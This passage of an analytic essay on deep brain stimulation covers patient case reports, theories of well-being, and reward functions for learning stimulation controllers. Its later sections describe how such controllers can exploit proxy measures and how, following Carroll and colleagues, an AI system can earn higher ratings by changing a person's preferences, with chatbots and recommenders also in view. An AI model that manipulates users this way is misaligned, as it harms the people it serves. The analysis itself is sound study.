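A 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease faced a much harsher choice. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes his admission to hospital three years after he received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated sense of his own importance, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. Adjusting the stimulation restored his judgement but impaired his movement so badly that he could not leave his bed.

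Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between too little and too much stimulation had shrunk as his disease progressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he once needed at least 2 milliamps to move and became manic above 3, so any setting in between was acceptable. If the disease then raises the minimum to 3.2, no acceptable setting remains, and a better control signal cannot create one. An adaptive device could at most switch him between being unable to move and being manic.

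His doctors asked him to choose while he was off stimulation and competent to decide. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily activities. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed there.

A controller designed to improve the patient's movement would have picked the same setting he did. One designed to improve his mood might have picked it too, if its measure didn't distinguish elation from recovery. But neither would have taken account of the debts or the loss of judgement, whereas he chose the setting knowing it would have these consequences.

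### A patient with her hand on the dial

Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, describe a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in the right side of her thalamus for chronic pain and could adjust the strength herself. According to the passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she discovered that stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were stronger when she ran it continuously at 75% of the maximum. She often added short bursts at full strength.

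At worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She kept stimulating herself despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. Over two years she also developed frequent anxiety attacks, feelings of unreality and excessive thirst, and became almost completely inactive. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities declined.

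A device that inferred her wishes from how she used the dial would have estimated that she wanted as much current as possible. But at times she begged others to limit her access, then demanded the stimulator back after a short break. More data on her dial use would not have settled which of these wishes to follow.

One case can show that addiction to stimulation is possible, but not how common it is. Mind Hacks mentions a similar 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his stimulator on and off.

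### Better movement and troubled marriages

These four patients had unusual reactions, but trouble at home can also follow a treatment that succeeds by its usual measures. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (Schüpbach et al., 2006) followed 29 people from before surgery until 18 to 24 months after it. Movement, daily activities and quality of life improved, and thinking did not change significantly. Social adjustment, which covers work, family and social life, did not improve. Conflicts arose in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 people who had worked before the operation went back to work.

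Outcomes varied widely around the average. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease* (Meyer, Montel and colleagues, 2013) reports that overall social adjustment improved in 28% of these patients, stayed the same in 34% and got worse in 38%. Patients' marriages and work lives were more likely to get worse than better.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that stimulation caused the trouble, since Parkinson's disease also strains marriages and ends careers. Meyer and colleagues also cite a team in Lebanon that had seen no such problems in 74 patients. The French researchers replied that patients there had good access to psychological support, and that a team has to look for these problems in long interviews.

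Some couples may have struggled because the treatment worked. A husband who has cared for his wife for ten years loses that role within weeks when she can dress and drive again. In other cases, stimulation may have changed behaviour directly. Cyron (2016), a neurosurgeon, writes in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* that some patients became aggressive towards relatives, and that moving the stimulation out of the subthalamic nucleus could stop the aggression within hours.

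A couple in the first situation needs advice, and less stimulation would only take away the wife's recovery. In the second, the settings are wrong. A good movement score can occur in both situations, so the clinician has to talk to the couple and perhaps try other settings.

Mood questionnaires can mislead in a similar way. Cyron warns that hypomania, a milder form of mania, can appear as improvement on depression and quality-of-life scales. The patient and the surgeon may be delighted while the patient's reckless behaviour dismays the family. A depression scale measures how far someone is below normal, so an elated patient can get an excellent score. If a controller were designed only to improve that score, nothing in its objective would make it stop when the patient reached an ordinary good mood.

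### How often does stimulation change people?

Ethicists have written a lot about stimulation and personality, perhaps more than the evidence justifies. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argue that the idea that DBS changes personality has become an unchallenged narrative. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a response to their review, 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes, and Gilbert and colleagues judged the evidence significant in only 8.

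Those figures are counts of papers, so they do not give the risk for someone considering surgery. Other evidence also suggests caution. In *Subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson disease*, 20 patients had less depression and anxiety two years after surgery, but their social adjustment had not changed, as in the study by Schüpbach and colleagues. Their personality traits had not changed either, so trouble in a marriage is not in itself evidence of a changed personality.

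The lack of evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality may partly reflect how personality is measured. Cyron argues that self-report scales will miss a patient's reduced ability to deal with other people's needs. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that claims of personality change have been overstated but don't think they should be dismissed. They doubt that the trials Gilbert and colleagues want could show whether stimulation directly changes people. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, note the lack of randomised trials.

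Gilbert and colleagues seem right that a few striking stories have had too much influence, and exaggerated fears could put people off a treatment that would help them. But the four cases involve mood, judgement and craving, and do not depend on a lasting change of personality. In at least three of them, the effect clearly depended on the stimulation setting. Even if such reactions are rare, a device that adjusts stimulation without a doctor present needs some way to deal with them.

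A change in personality may also be welcome. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that in OCD it can be part of recovery, because a person freed from intrusive thoughts behaves more as she wants to. Leentjens and colleagues compare personality change to the way people revise their sense of themselves after a divorce or a bereavement. They would ask whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. That question works for many patients, but a manic man who is running up debts may well find his condition liberating even though it is harming him.

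### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life is going for the person living it. Schermer distinguishes three kinds of theory. Mental state theories count only how the person feels. Preference theories count whether people get what they want, usually provided they are well informed. Objective theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. An obvious candidate in medicine is the ability to function, for example to move, work and look after oneself.

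Applied to the four patients, they give roughly these answers:

| Patient | Felt happiness | Informed preference | Functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with OCD | Keep the happy setting | Keep it if she still wants it after learning the alternatives | Look for a setting that reduces the compulsions |
| German man | Try 4 volts | Raise the voltage if he understands the risks | Stay at 3 volts unless more would help him live his life |
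| Dutch man | Depends on how mania and being bedridden feel over time | Follow the choice he made off stimulation | Depends on whether movement or judgement matters more |
| Woman with the dial | Allow it only if the pleasure outweighs the later anxiety | Depends on which of her wishes counts | Limit her access |

None of the three views gives a reason to turn the first woman's stimulator off and leave it off. She felt happier with it on, and she wanted it on. Her compulsions were no better, but nothing suggests they were worse, so the functioning view only supports searching for another setting. If the search failed, the setting that made her happy would still be at least as good as no stimulation on all three views. Denys's decision makes most sense if another setting might have worked, or if her happiness was causing some harm he did not mention.

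Happiness looks worst as a target when a device measures it only from moment to moment. Even someone who thinks only feelings matter can object to what happened to the woman with the dial, because her two years of anxiety attacks count too. But a controller that responded to her pleasure at each moment would have repeatedly raised the current long before the anxiety appeared.

Schermer has a deeper objection to happiness as the target, based on Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and live in contact with reality, not only feel as if they do. Schermer thinks the argument also applies to the woman with OCD. The current made her happy, though nothing in her circumstances gave her a reason to be, and living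 that way seems like living an illusion.

The comparison is not entirely fair to her. People in Nozick's machine have false beliefs about what is happening to them, but she presumably knew that she still had compulsions, and she knew that the settings were making her happy, since she asked Denys to keep them. Requiring a reason for happiness would also count against treating depression. Stimulation that lifts a severe depression does not change the patient's circumstances, but few people would call the relief an illusion.

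A more useful test might be whether the patient's mood still responds to events. Someone who has recovered from depression can be pleased by a friend's visit and upset by bad news, but a patient whose stimulator keeps her at ten out of ten cannot get any happier about the visit and may not mind the news. Synofzik had this worry about the German man, and a clinician can check for it by following a patient's mood through a few ordinary weeks.

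Schermer finds the philosopher Wayne Sumner's account of well-being more convincing than the purely objective view. Sumner holds that a person is doing well if she finds her life satisfying and judges that it is going well, provided that she is informed about her situation and her values are her own. Schermer concludes that the happy setting probably did not improve the woman's well-being, though it might have if she would otherwise have been miserable as well as disabled. But the only evidence of the woman's judgement is her request, which favours the happy setting. Whether the setting improved her well-being on Sumner's account therefore depends on whether that request expressed her own values.

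### Is happiness the doctor's business?

Denys's reason was that doctors relieve suffering and should not provide happiness. He did not appeal to a theory of well-being. Schermer replies that this depends on what health is. If health means the normal functioning of the human body and mind, Denys was right, because the patient's functioning had not changed. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt instead defines health as the ability to reach one's vital goals, and happiness could well be one of them. That definition may be too broad, because an athlete who badly wants to become an accomplished high jumper and can't would count as a patient.

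Relieving suffering is also hard to distinguish from promoting happiness in this case. If the compulsions still took up her day but no longer tormented her, Denys had relieved some of the suffering her illness caused.

In depression, feeling better is even harder to distinguish from getting better, because low mood is itself a symptom. The neurologist Helen Mayberg told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, regards the inability to feel pleasure as the central symptom of depression, so in his view restoring pleasure is the treatment. A device that stimulates in response to signs of low mood would need different stopping points depending on which of them is right.

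Schermer also argues that surgeons' time and equipment are scarce and should go first to the seriously ill. This is a good reason not to operate on healthy people who want to be happier, but it is much weaker once someone has the implant. Nautilus puts the system at $20,000 and the operation and hospital care at $50,000 to $100,000. A $5,000 battery lasts three to five years, so leaving a stimulator on costs about $1,000 to $1,700 a year in batteries, plus check-ups and minor surgery for each battery replacement.

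Schermer's better argument is that a doctor may be permitted to do something without having a duty to do it. Respect for autonomy protects patients from treatment they do not want, but it does not entitle them to every treatment they ask for. Doctors also have no special training in how people should live. Schermer concludes that turning off the stimulator was probably justified.

But turning off a device that a patient wants to keep on is also an intervention in her brain. It is easier to defend during programming, when doctor and patient both understand that the settings are provisional, than after she has lived with a setting for a year. The distinction between acting and declining to act hardly helps with an automatic controller, because the device has to apply some setting every second, even if that setting is zero. Its designers cannot leave the decision to a doctor's discretion at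 the bedside, as Schermer does, unless they program the device to pause at some point so that the doctor can decide.

Synofzik and his colleagues made a different argument. According to Nautilus, they didn't think raising someone's happiness with stimulation was necessarily unethical, but they had no evidence that a higher setting would benefit the patient, and the treatment is expensive. They also noted that patients don't choose the settings of their heart pacemakers. As Nautilus points out, this comparison is weak because few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone knows something about their own mood. The lack of evidence is a better reason to refuse a higher setting, though a trial could provide that evidence.

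### A preference that the current may have produced

Stimulation can affect what people choose. Nachev and colleagues studied patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain and found that stimulation made their decisions riskier. If a patient receiving this stimulation asks for more, the current may have contributed to the request.

This does not make such a patient incompetent. Schermer points out that the woman with OCD could probably understand and weigh the relevant facts, which is what most accounts of competence require. It is harder to decide whether a preference produced by stimulation is still the person's own. Drawing on other philosophers, Schermer argues that the preference is hers if she knows how the change came about and approves of it afterwards. Others hold that she must approve beforehand.

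A patient's approval after treatment is a weak test of a stimulation setting when the stimulation can itself produce approval. A setting that made patients content with whatever happened to them would pass every time. Knowing the cause of their contentment might not weaken it, just as knowing you have drunk three glasses of wine doesn't make you sober. Depression ratings have the same problem when stimulation can change how patients rate their mood as well as the mood itself.

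A patient's approval before treatment has the opposite weakness, because illness also shapes what people want. Someone with severe depression may refuse treatment because she cannot imagine feeling better or thinks she doesn't deserve to. But if a doctor discounts every preference influenced by an abnormal brain state, a very ill patient may have no preferences left that count. Schermer rejects that standard as too demanding and accepts that people can adapt their goals to an illness and still hold them as their own.

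The Dutch man's choice shows how hard it is to find a neutral state in which to make such a decision. He could think clearly when he chose, but he was bedridden, and anyone in that position might accept a great deal to move again. A manic man could easily underrate what he was losing. His doctors were right to prefer the answer he gave when he could understand both options, though he still gave it under pressure.

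The German man's request is less suspect than it first appears, because he made it at 3 volts, in a roughly normal mood, a day after trying 4 volts. His memory of the higher setting surely influenced him, but the setting itself was not affecting him when he asked. Synofzik could still refuse because of the risks and the lack of evidence, but he had little basis for treating the request as a product of euphoria.

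### Asking twice, deciding in advance and waiting

The simplest remedy is to ask patients with the stimulator on and again with it off. Schermer thinks approval in both states would be reassuring, though not strictly necessary. Denys could easily have done this with the woman with OCD by turning the stimulator off, waiting for the happiness to pass and asking whether she wanted it back. If she had said yes, he could no longer have attributed her request to the stimulation alone.

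When the answers differ, somebody still has to choose one. In the Dutch man's case, the choice can be based on competence, because he was competent in only one of the two states. That criterion would not help if a patient understood the situation both times. Turning the stimulator off also brings back the illness, and in some people with depression the benefit may take weeks to wear off, so the second interview would have to wait.

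In an advance directive, a patient writes down while competent what doctors should do if stimulation later changes what she asks for. It works only if someone will follow it when she objects. The Dutch man's committal was somewhat like a directive, because he agreed while clear-headed to a restriction that would hold when he was manic. The woman with the dial tried something similar when she asked others to limit her access, but the arrangement failed each time she demanded the device back.

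People can only write directives about situations they foresee. Before surgery, the woman with OCD had no reason to decide what should happen if she became happy but still had her compulsions. Doctors could now describe her case to new patients and ask what they would want. But a patient who has been miserable for twenty years may not know how much she would value feeling happy, and it would be harsh to hold her to a guess. A directive that limits the current for a few weeks and is then reviewed is easier to defend than one that binds her permanently.

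Waiting before making a new stimulation setting permanent is useful when the setting's effect on mood is temporary. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had hypomanic phases lasting about two days after a change in settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed these phases and wished they would continue, though two found their high spirits a bit too much. A one-week wait would outlast such reactions, but it would be too short for the hypomania that Cyron describes after Parkinson's surgery, which may take some weeks to subside.

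The setting during the wait also matters, because the patient may become attached to the higher setting if she waits there, but learns nothing about living with it if she waits at the lower one. While she is at the lower setting, she and her doctor could agree to try the higher one until a set date and then go back. She would make the final decision some days after returning.

Relatives could report during the trial on sleep, spending and behaviour at home. This would help when patients do not recognise that their mental state is harming them, a problem that *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* raises. But relatives have their own interests. Cyron notes that stimulation sometimes restores a patient's original personality, which no longer fits a family that has adapted to the illness. A husband may honestly report that his wife has become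 difficult when she has only started making her own decisions again.

This kind of trial would have suited the German man, who was well enough to judge the result and might have kept coming to his check-ups. It would probably not have helped the woman with the dial, because she already knew what both states were like and wanted the stimulator back after every break.

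## Controllers that learn from a reward function

Synofzik and his patient settled on 3 volts by talking about mood, anxiety and the battery. A controller that learns by trial and error instead needs a formula that turns everything its designers care about into a single number, the reward. Several recent designs for Parkinson's disease base that number almost entirely on brain rhythms and the amount of stimulation, and their designers have tested them only in computer models. A team at Duke University has tried learned controllers in four patients, and other researchers have tuned stimulation to patients' ratings and preferences. Ratings can reflect more of what matters to a patient, but stimulation can also change how the patient rates things.

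### How these controllers learn

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly reads a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. For a stimulator, the state might be the last few beta readings and the action a new amplitude. The program searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number just under 1 that makes later rewards count less. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

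At first the program's choices are nearly random. After each step it corrects its estimate of how good the action was, using the reward it received and the estimated value of the next state. Neural networks usually store these estimates, because there are too many states to list.

A bandit method is simpler because it ignores any effect one choice may have on the next. It keeps an average reward for each option and divides its time between trying uncertain options and repeating the best one so far. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts.

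Both methods learn partly by trying poor settings, which is harmless in a computer model but could leave a patient shaking.

### Three controllers tested in simulation

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller meant to learn with less trial and error. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Carter, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained on a computer simulation, which the paper calls a brain-on-chip model, and designed to use only signals that an implant could measure in a patient. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, replaces the neural network with a bandit method simple enough to run on a small chip.

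| | Ravivarapu and colleagues | Carter and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Average of recent beta power | Six measures of activity in two brain regions | None, though a change in beta or a timer restarts the search |
| Action | Pulse or no pulse, every 2 milliseconds | Pulse rate and amplitude, every 100 milliseconds | One of 31 combinations of pulse rate and amplitude, for a second at a time |
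| Reward based on | Beta power | Slow activity in the pallidum, pulse rate, amplitude | Beta power, stimulation-free time, current |
| Test bed | Computer model | Computer model | Computer model, with the program also running on microcontrollers |
| Result | Beta 8 to 16% lower than with a standard learning method | Slow activity 7% lower and average current 31% lower than with continuous stimulation | Beta 47% lower and average current 56% lower than with continuous stimulation |
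| Patients | None | None | None |

Ravivarapu and colleagues' reward depends on whether beta is above or below a threshold of 0.35:

below: reward = (10 × (beta − 0.35))²

otherwise: reward = −(10 × (beta − 0.35))²

The paper describes this reward as discouraging unnecessary stimulation, but the reward contains no term for stimulation. It also rises faster as beta falls, and is highest when beta is zero. A drop from 0.35 to 0.25 adds 1 point, and a further drop to 0.15 adds another 3.

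The team interprets the higher rewards as better "behavioral performance", but the model does not simulate behaviour. The best average reward, 0.23, is the reward formula applied to an average beta of 0.302. Each training episode lasted only 60 milliseconds, less than one cycle of a 13-hertz wave. Gupta and colleagues found that in their own model, less than half a second of signal was not enough to tell better settings from worse ones.

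Carter and colleagues used a weighted sum:

reward = −0.68 × slow activity − 0.32 × (0.85 × pulse rate + 0.15 × amplitude)

The slow activity is power at 1 to 20 hertz in a signal that reflects the input to neurons in the globus pallidus internus. The pulse rate and amplitude are fractions of their maximums, 185 pulses a second and 5,000 microamps per square centimetre. The team weighted the pulse rate heavily because high rates can cause a weak voice, eye movement problems and nausea, and the formula accounts for side effects in no other way.

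The trained controller nevertheless used a slightly higher average pulse rate than continuous stimulation did, 135 against 130 pulses a second. Its average amplitude was much lower, at 1,690 against 2,500. Putting these figures into the bracket gives:

trained controller: 0.85 × 135/185 + 0.15 × 1,690/5,000 = 0.671

continuous: 0.85 × 130/185 + 0.15 × 2,500/5,000 = 0.672

The two were almost equal on the formula's measure of power use and side effects. The saving in current came from lower amplitude, which has little weight in the formula, while the pulse rate, which had worried the designers, increased.

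The bandit controller tries each of its 31 settings for a second, discards the six worst and then mostly repeats the best of the rest. On the microcontrollers it settled in 43 to 94 seconds, almost always on 155 pulses a second at the lowest amplitude above zero. Beta power in the model fell from 896,000 units without treatment to 189,951, which is 45% below the 348,000 in the healthy version of the model. Gupta and colleagues take beta power that stays below the healthy level as a sign that symptoms are suppressed, but nobody has shown that a patient with about half the normal amount would be well.

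A reward function can avoid this overshoot by penalising beta only above a threshold, as in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues, 2026). Below the threshold, the controller can increase its reward only by using less current. In a model of a rat's brain, the controller reduced beta by 45% and used 80% less electrical charge than continuous stimulation. It scores best by holding beta just under the threshold with as little current as possible, so the result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Clinicians already struggle to set thresholds for the commercial devices.

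### What the weights decide

The bandit controller's reward is:

reward = −0.7 × beta + 0.1 × stimulation-free time − 0.2 × current

Gupta and colleagues scale each quantity to lie between 0 and 1. More beta or more current lowers the reward, and more time without stimulation raises it.

The middle term probably makes little difference. Each pulse lasts 0.3 milliseconds, so the current is off for about 95% of the time at 180 pulses a second and 98% at 55. If the program averages this over each one-second trial, the two rates' scores on this term differ by about 0.004 points. The choice then depends on how much extra beta the designers will accept to save current.

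Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller has to choose between two settings:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Stimulation-free time | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Current | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Reward with current weighted at −0.2 | −0.165 | **−0.153** |
| Reward with current weighted at −0.1 | **−0.105** | −0.133 |

For setting A, the first reward is −0.7 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.60 = −0.165. With the published weights, setting B has the higher reward. If a designer halves the weight on current from 0.2 to 0.1, A has the higher reward, although the patient and the two settings are the same. The ranking switches at a weight of 0.17.

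Suppose setting A makes the patient slur his words. Whether he can hold a phone conversation depends on a number that someone chose with the battery in mind. The formula has no term for speech, mood, thinking, memory, walking, sleep, dyskinesia or impulsive behaviour. The other two formulas also omit these, except for the side effects that Carter and colleagues hoped to limit through the pulse rate.

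Adding more terms to the reward function would not help much in these simulations, because the models represent each brain region with about ten neurons and do not simulate speech or mood. Both the extra terms and their weights would require data from patients. A patient who teaches and a patient who works alone in a garden might reasonably disagree about how heavily to weight clear speech against lower beta activity.

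### Lower beta without relief

Tremor can weaken the beta rhythm, as Piña-Fuentes and colleagues suggested when two of their patients began to shake on adaptive stimulation. Imagine a setting C that uses very little current and lets a tremor return. The tremor holds beta at 0.25, the current is 0.10 and the stimulation-free time is 0.98:

−0.7 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 0.10 = −0.097

Setting C scores higher than both A and B, even with the lower weight on current. The controller has found a setting that gives fairly low beta and a long battery life, but with it the patient can't hold a cup.

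Beta power also falls during sleep and movement, so a setting that made someone drowsy or restless could earn a high reward. Gupta and colleagues count only power between 13 and 35 hertz, so if stimulation slowed a rhythm from 14 to 12 hertz, the reward would rise even if the patient was just as stiff as before. Nobody has shown that a learning controller would find such settings in a real brain, but Goodhart's law is a greater risk for a learning controller than for a fixed threshold rule.

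Gupta and colleagues allow for patient complaints. In one simulation, a patient reports discomfort in the 75th round, and the program deletes the winning setting. By the 111th round it has settled on the setting with the next-best reward. This correction is quick, and easier to make with a list of settings than with a neural network. But the program picks the replacement using the same reward formula, so the new setting may well cause the same discomfort. The patient also has to notice the problem and connect it to the stimulator, which is much easier with tingling than with poor judgement.

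### Offline learning in four patients

In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested learned controllers in four patients at Duke. All four had a research version of Medtronic's implant and came to the clinic about once a month. Between visits, the program learned offline from stored recordings, so most of the trial and error took place without the patient. The earliest recordings came from sessions with random stimulation amplitudes, above a lower limit the team set for safety.

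The state was the last ten beta readings, taken two seconds apart. The action was an amplitude between zero and the patient's usual fixed setting, so the controller could never give more than a clinician had already approved. The reward was:

beta below the threshold: −0.3 × amplitude

otherwise: −1 − 0.3 × amplitude

An amplitude of 1 is the usual setting. Full stimulation that keeps beta below the threshold scores −0.3, and half stimulation that does the same scores −0.15. Going from half to full stimulation therefore increases the expected score for a single step only if it adds more than 15 percentage points to the chance of keeping beta below the threshold.

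If beta stays above the threshold whatever the device does, the reward formula gives full stimulation a score of −1.3 and no stimulation a score of −1. The highest-scoring policy is then to switch off, even though the patient may be at their worst. A threshold device would stay at its upper limit. The Duke team reports no such case, but a minimum amplitude would be a sensible precaution at home, since tremor returned within seconds at low amplitude in two of the four patients.

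The learned controllers used 20 to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation. In most comparisons, beta, hand-grasping speed, tremor and the patients' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two. Gao and colleagues conclude that the controllers work as well as continuous stimulation. The data don't establish this, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Each patient spent only about three to four and a half hours on learned controllers, in supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, so nobody knows how the controllers would perform over a week at home.

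The training reward did not include the patients' ratings. Patients gave one score from 1 to 10 at the end of each session, while the controller made a decision every two seconds, so the ratings were too sparse to teach it which decisions had been good. The team used them in a separate program that predicts how well a new controller would perform before a patient tries it. For all four patients, this program gave one extra point of satisfaction the same weight as one extra grasp per second. Ratings can therefore help decide which controllers a patient tries, although each controller has learned only from beta and amplitude.

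### Learning from what patients prefer

A program can also use the patient's own judgement to search for a good fixed setting. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) compared this with optimising a symptom. Two patients held a handle while a robot turned their forearm and measured its stiffness. A program searched for the pulse rate that reduced stiffness most, using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and picks the most informative setting to try next. After each change, the patient also said whether the new setting was better than the last.

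The program chose the highest rate each patient could tolerate, 155 pulses a second for one and 185 for the other. The patients' preferences indicated rates between 70 and 110, roughly the lowest that still relieved nearly all of the stiffness. Higher rates barely reduced the stiffness measured by the robot any further, and presumably had drawbacks for the patients that it did not record. This is only a demonstration in two patients, but it shows that a measured symptom and a patient's preference can lead to different settings in the same session.

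Louie and colleagues asked for comparisons because people find it hard to put a number on how they feel but are good at saying which of two things they prefer. Their model assumes that each setting has a hidden value to the patient and that choices are somewhat noisy:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((value of A − value of B) ÷ (√2 × σ))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability, and σ is the amount of noise. If A is worth one unit more than B and σ is 1, the patient should choose A about 76% of the time. The program uses a series of choices to estimate the value of every setting, including ones the patient never tried.

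With this method, designers do not have to choose weights for speech or comfort, because patients weigh these effects themselves. But patients can only weigh what they notice during a short test. A patient who compares two settings for a minute each cannot tell which one will disrupt her sleep or strain her marriage.

Ratings matter even more in psychiatry. *Invasive Brain Mapping Identifies Personalized Therapeutic Neuromodulation Targets for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2025) describes a search that began with 49 possible targets in one participant's brain. The team tested 21 of them for five minutes each, then ran 20-minute tests of the six settings that brought the greatest immediate relief. During the longer tests, neither the participant nor the assessing clinicians knew which setting was on or whether it was a sham. The participant rated obsessions, compulsions, distress, anxiety,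 depression and energy from 0 to 100. Blinding guards against the effects of expectation on these ratings, but it can't separate relief from a pleasant feeling produced by the stimulation.

*In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) calls self-reports noisy and subjective and proposes replacing them with an objective measure that could test a setting in seconds or minutes. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (2025) tests this approach in six rats. A program adjusted the stimulation amplitude after every trial of a task to make the rats respond faster, and in all six it settled on an amplitude that did. Reaction time is harder to distort than a mood rating, but it is also a proxy. A person can respond faster by thinking more clearly or by answering hastily, so a program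 for patients would at least have to count errors too.

### When treatment changes the person giving the ratings

A controller that learns from a patient's ratings can raise them by improving her condition or by changing how she judges it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem in general, mostly with recommender systems and chatbots in mind. In their model, a person's cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no policy is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach, the designers have to decide which of these functions should count.

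Take an invented patient who rates her week from 0 to 10. A moderate setting keeps her in her ordinary state of mind, or returns her to it by the following week. A high setting makes her elated from the following week on. Her two selves disagree about the settings:

| | Moderate setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by her ordinary self | 6 | 2 |
| Rating by her elated self | 4 | 9 |

She starts in her ordinary state, and the controller adds up her ratings over ten weeks:

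always moderate: 10 × 6 = 60

always high: 2 + 9 × 9 = 83

The high setting earns the most reward, although the patient disliked it when she could still compare it with her normal life. The controller can find this policy without any concept of elation, just by learning that one bad week leads to nine excellent scores.

The controller's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over two weeks, the moderate setting has the higher total, 12 to 11, but over three weeks the high setting does, 20 to 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two selves and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed self gives higher average ratings in the long run, a controller that plans far enough ahead will always change the person.

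They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. Applied to the invented patient, with "no action" meaning that she stays on the moderate setting, the rules give these results:

| Whose ratings count | Setting chosen | Problem for a brain stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Her current self, week by week | High | Rewards the device for producing a state of mind that gives high ratings |
| Her final self, judging all ten weeks | High | Ignores every objection she made before the change |
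| Her initial self | Moderate | If she was elated or severely depressed at the start, that judgement applies for good |
| The self she would have been with no action | Moderate | For someone with untreated depression, that self may be very ill |
| Her current self, but the device may not change her | Moderate | Rules out treating depression, since recovery changes how a person judges her life |
| Her current self, looking only one week ahead | Moderate | Misses harm that builds up slowly, and still allows changes that pay off at once |
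| One self chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which self is the right one |
| All her possible selves, none of whom may end up worse off than with no action | Moderate | May forbid any change, and depends on what "no action" means |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of these rules either allows influence people would object to or is too cautious to be much use. Five of the eight lead to the moderate setting here, but mostly because the patient in the example starts out well.

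The same ratings in the table could describe a patient whose first self is severely depressed, expects nothing from treatment and would rather be left alone, and whose second self has recovered. Most people would want the device to choose the high setting for this patient. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a different example, in which a new story changes the right answer without changing the mathematics. A controller that receives only the ratings would need other information, such as a clinician's assessment, to distinguish a recovered patient from a manic one.

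For an implant, the safety of requiring every self to agree depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the moderate setting, the high setting fails, because the patient's ordinary self would score it 20 over ten weeks instead of 60. Suppose instead that the baseline is a stimulator that is switched off, which both selves would score 0. The high setting then passes, because her ordinary self scores it 20 and her elated self scores it 90. The moderate setting also passes, with scores of 60 and 40, and the rule gives no way to choose between the two settings. Almost any setting is better than none for a patient who is very ill without stimulation, so the old fixed setting is a safer baseline when there is one.

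A short planning horizon protects a patient with an implant less than it might protect someone using an app, because stimulation can lift mood within seconds, while a recommender system may need months to change what a person wants. If the mood change comes before the patient's rating, even a controller that looks only one step ahead will learn to cause it.

One partial remedy would be to collect ratings only after the patient has returned to a reference setting, for example after a time-limited trial of a higher one. But the controller would then have very little data to learn from. Ravivarapu and colleagues designed their controller to learn from few examples, and it still used 4,500. At one rating a week, a patient would need about 86 years to provide that many.

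## Who can override the device and who oversees it

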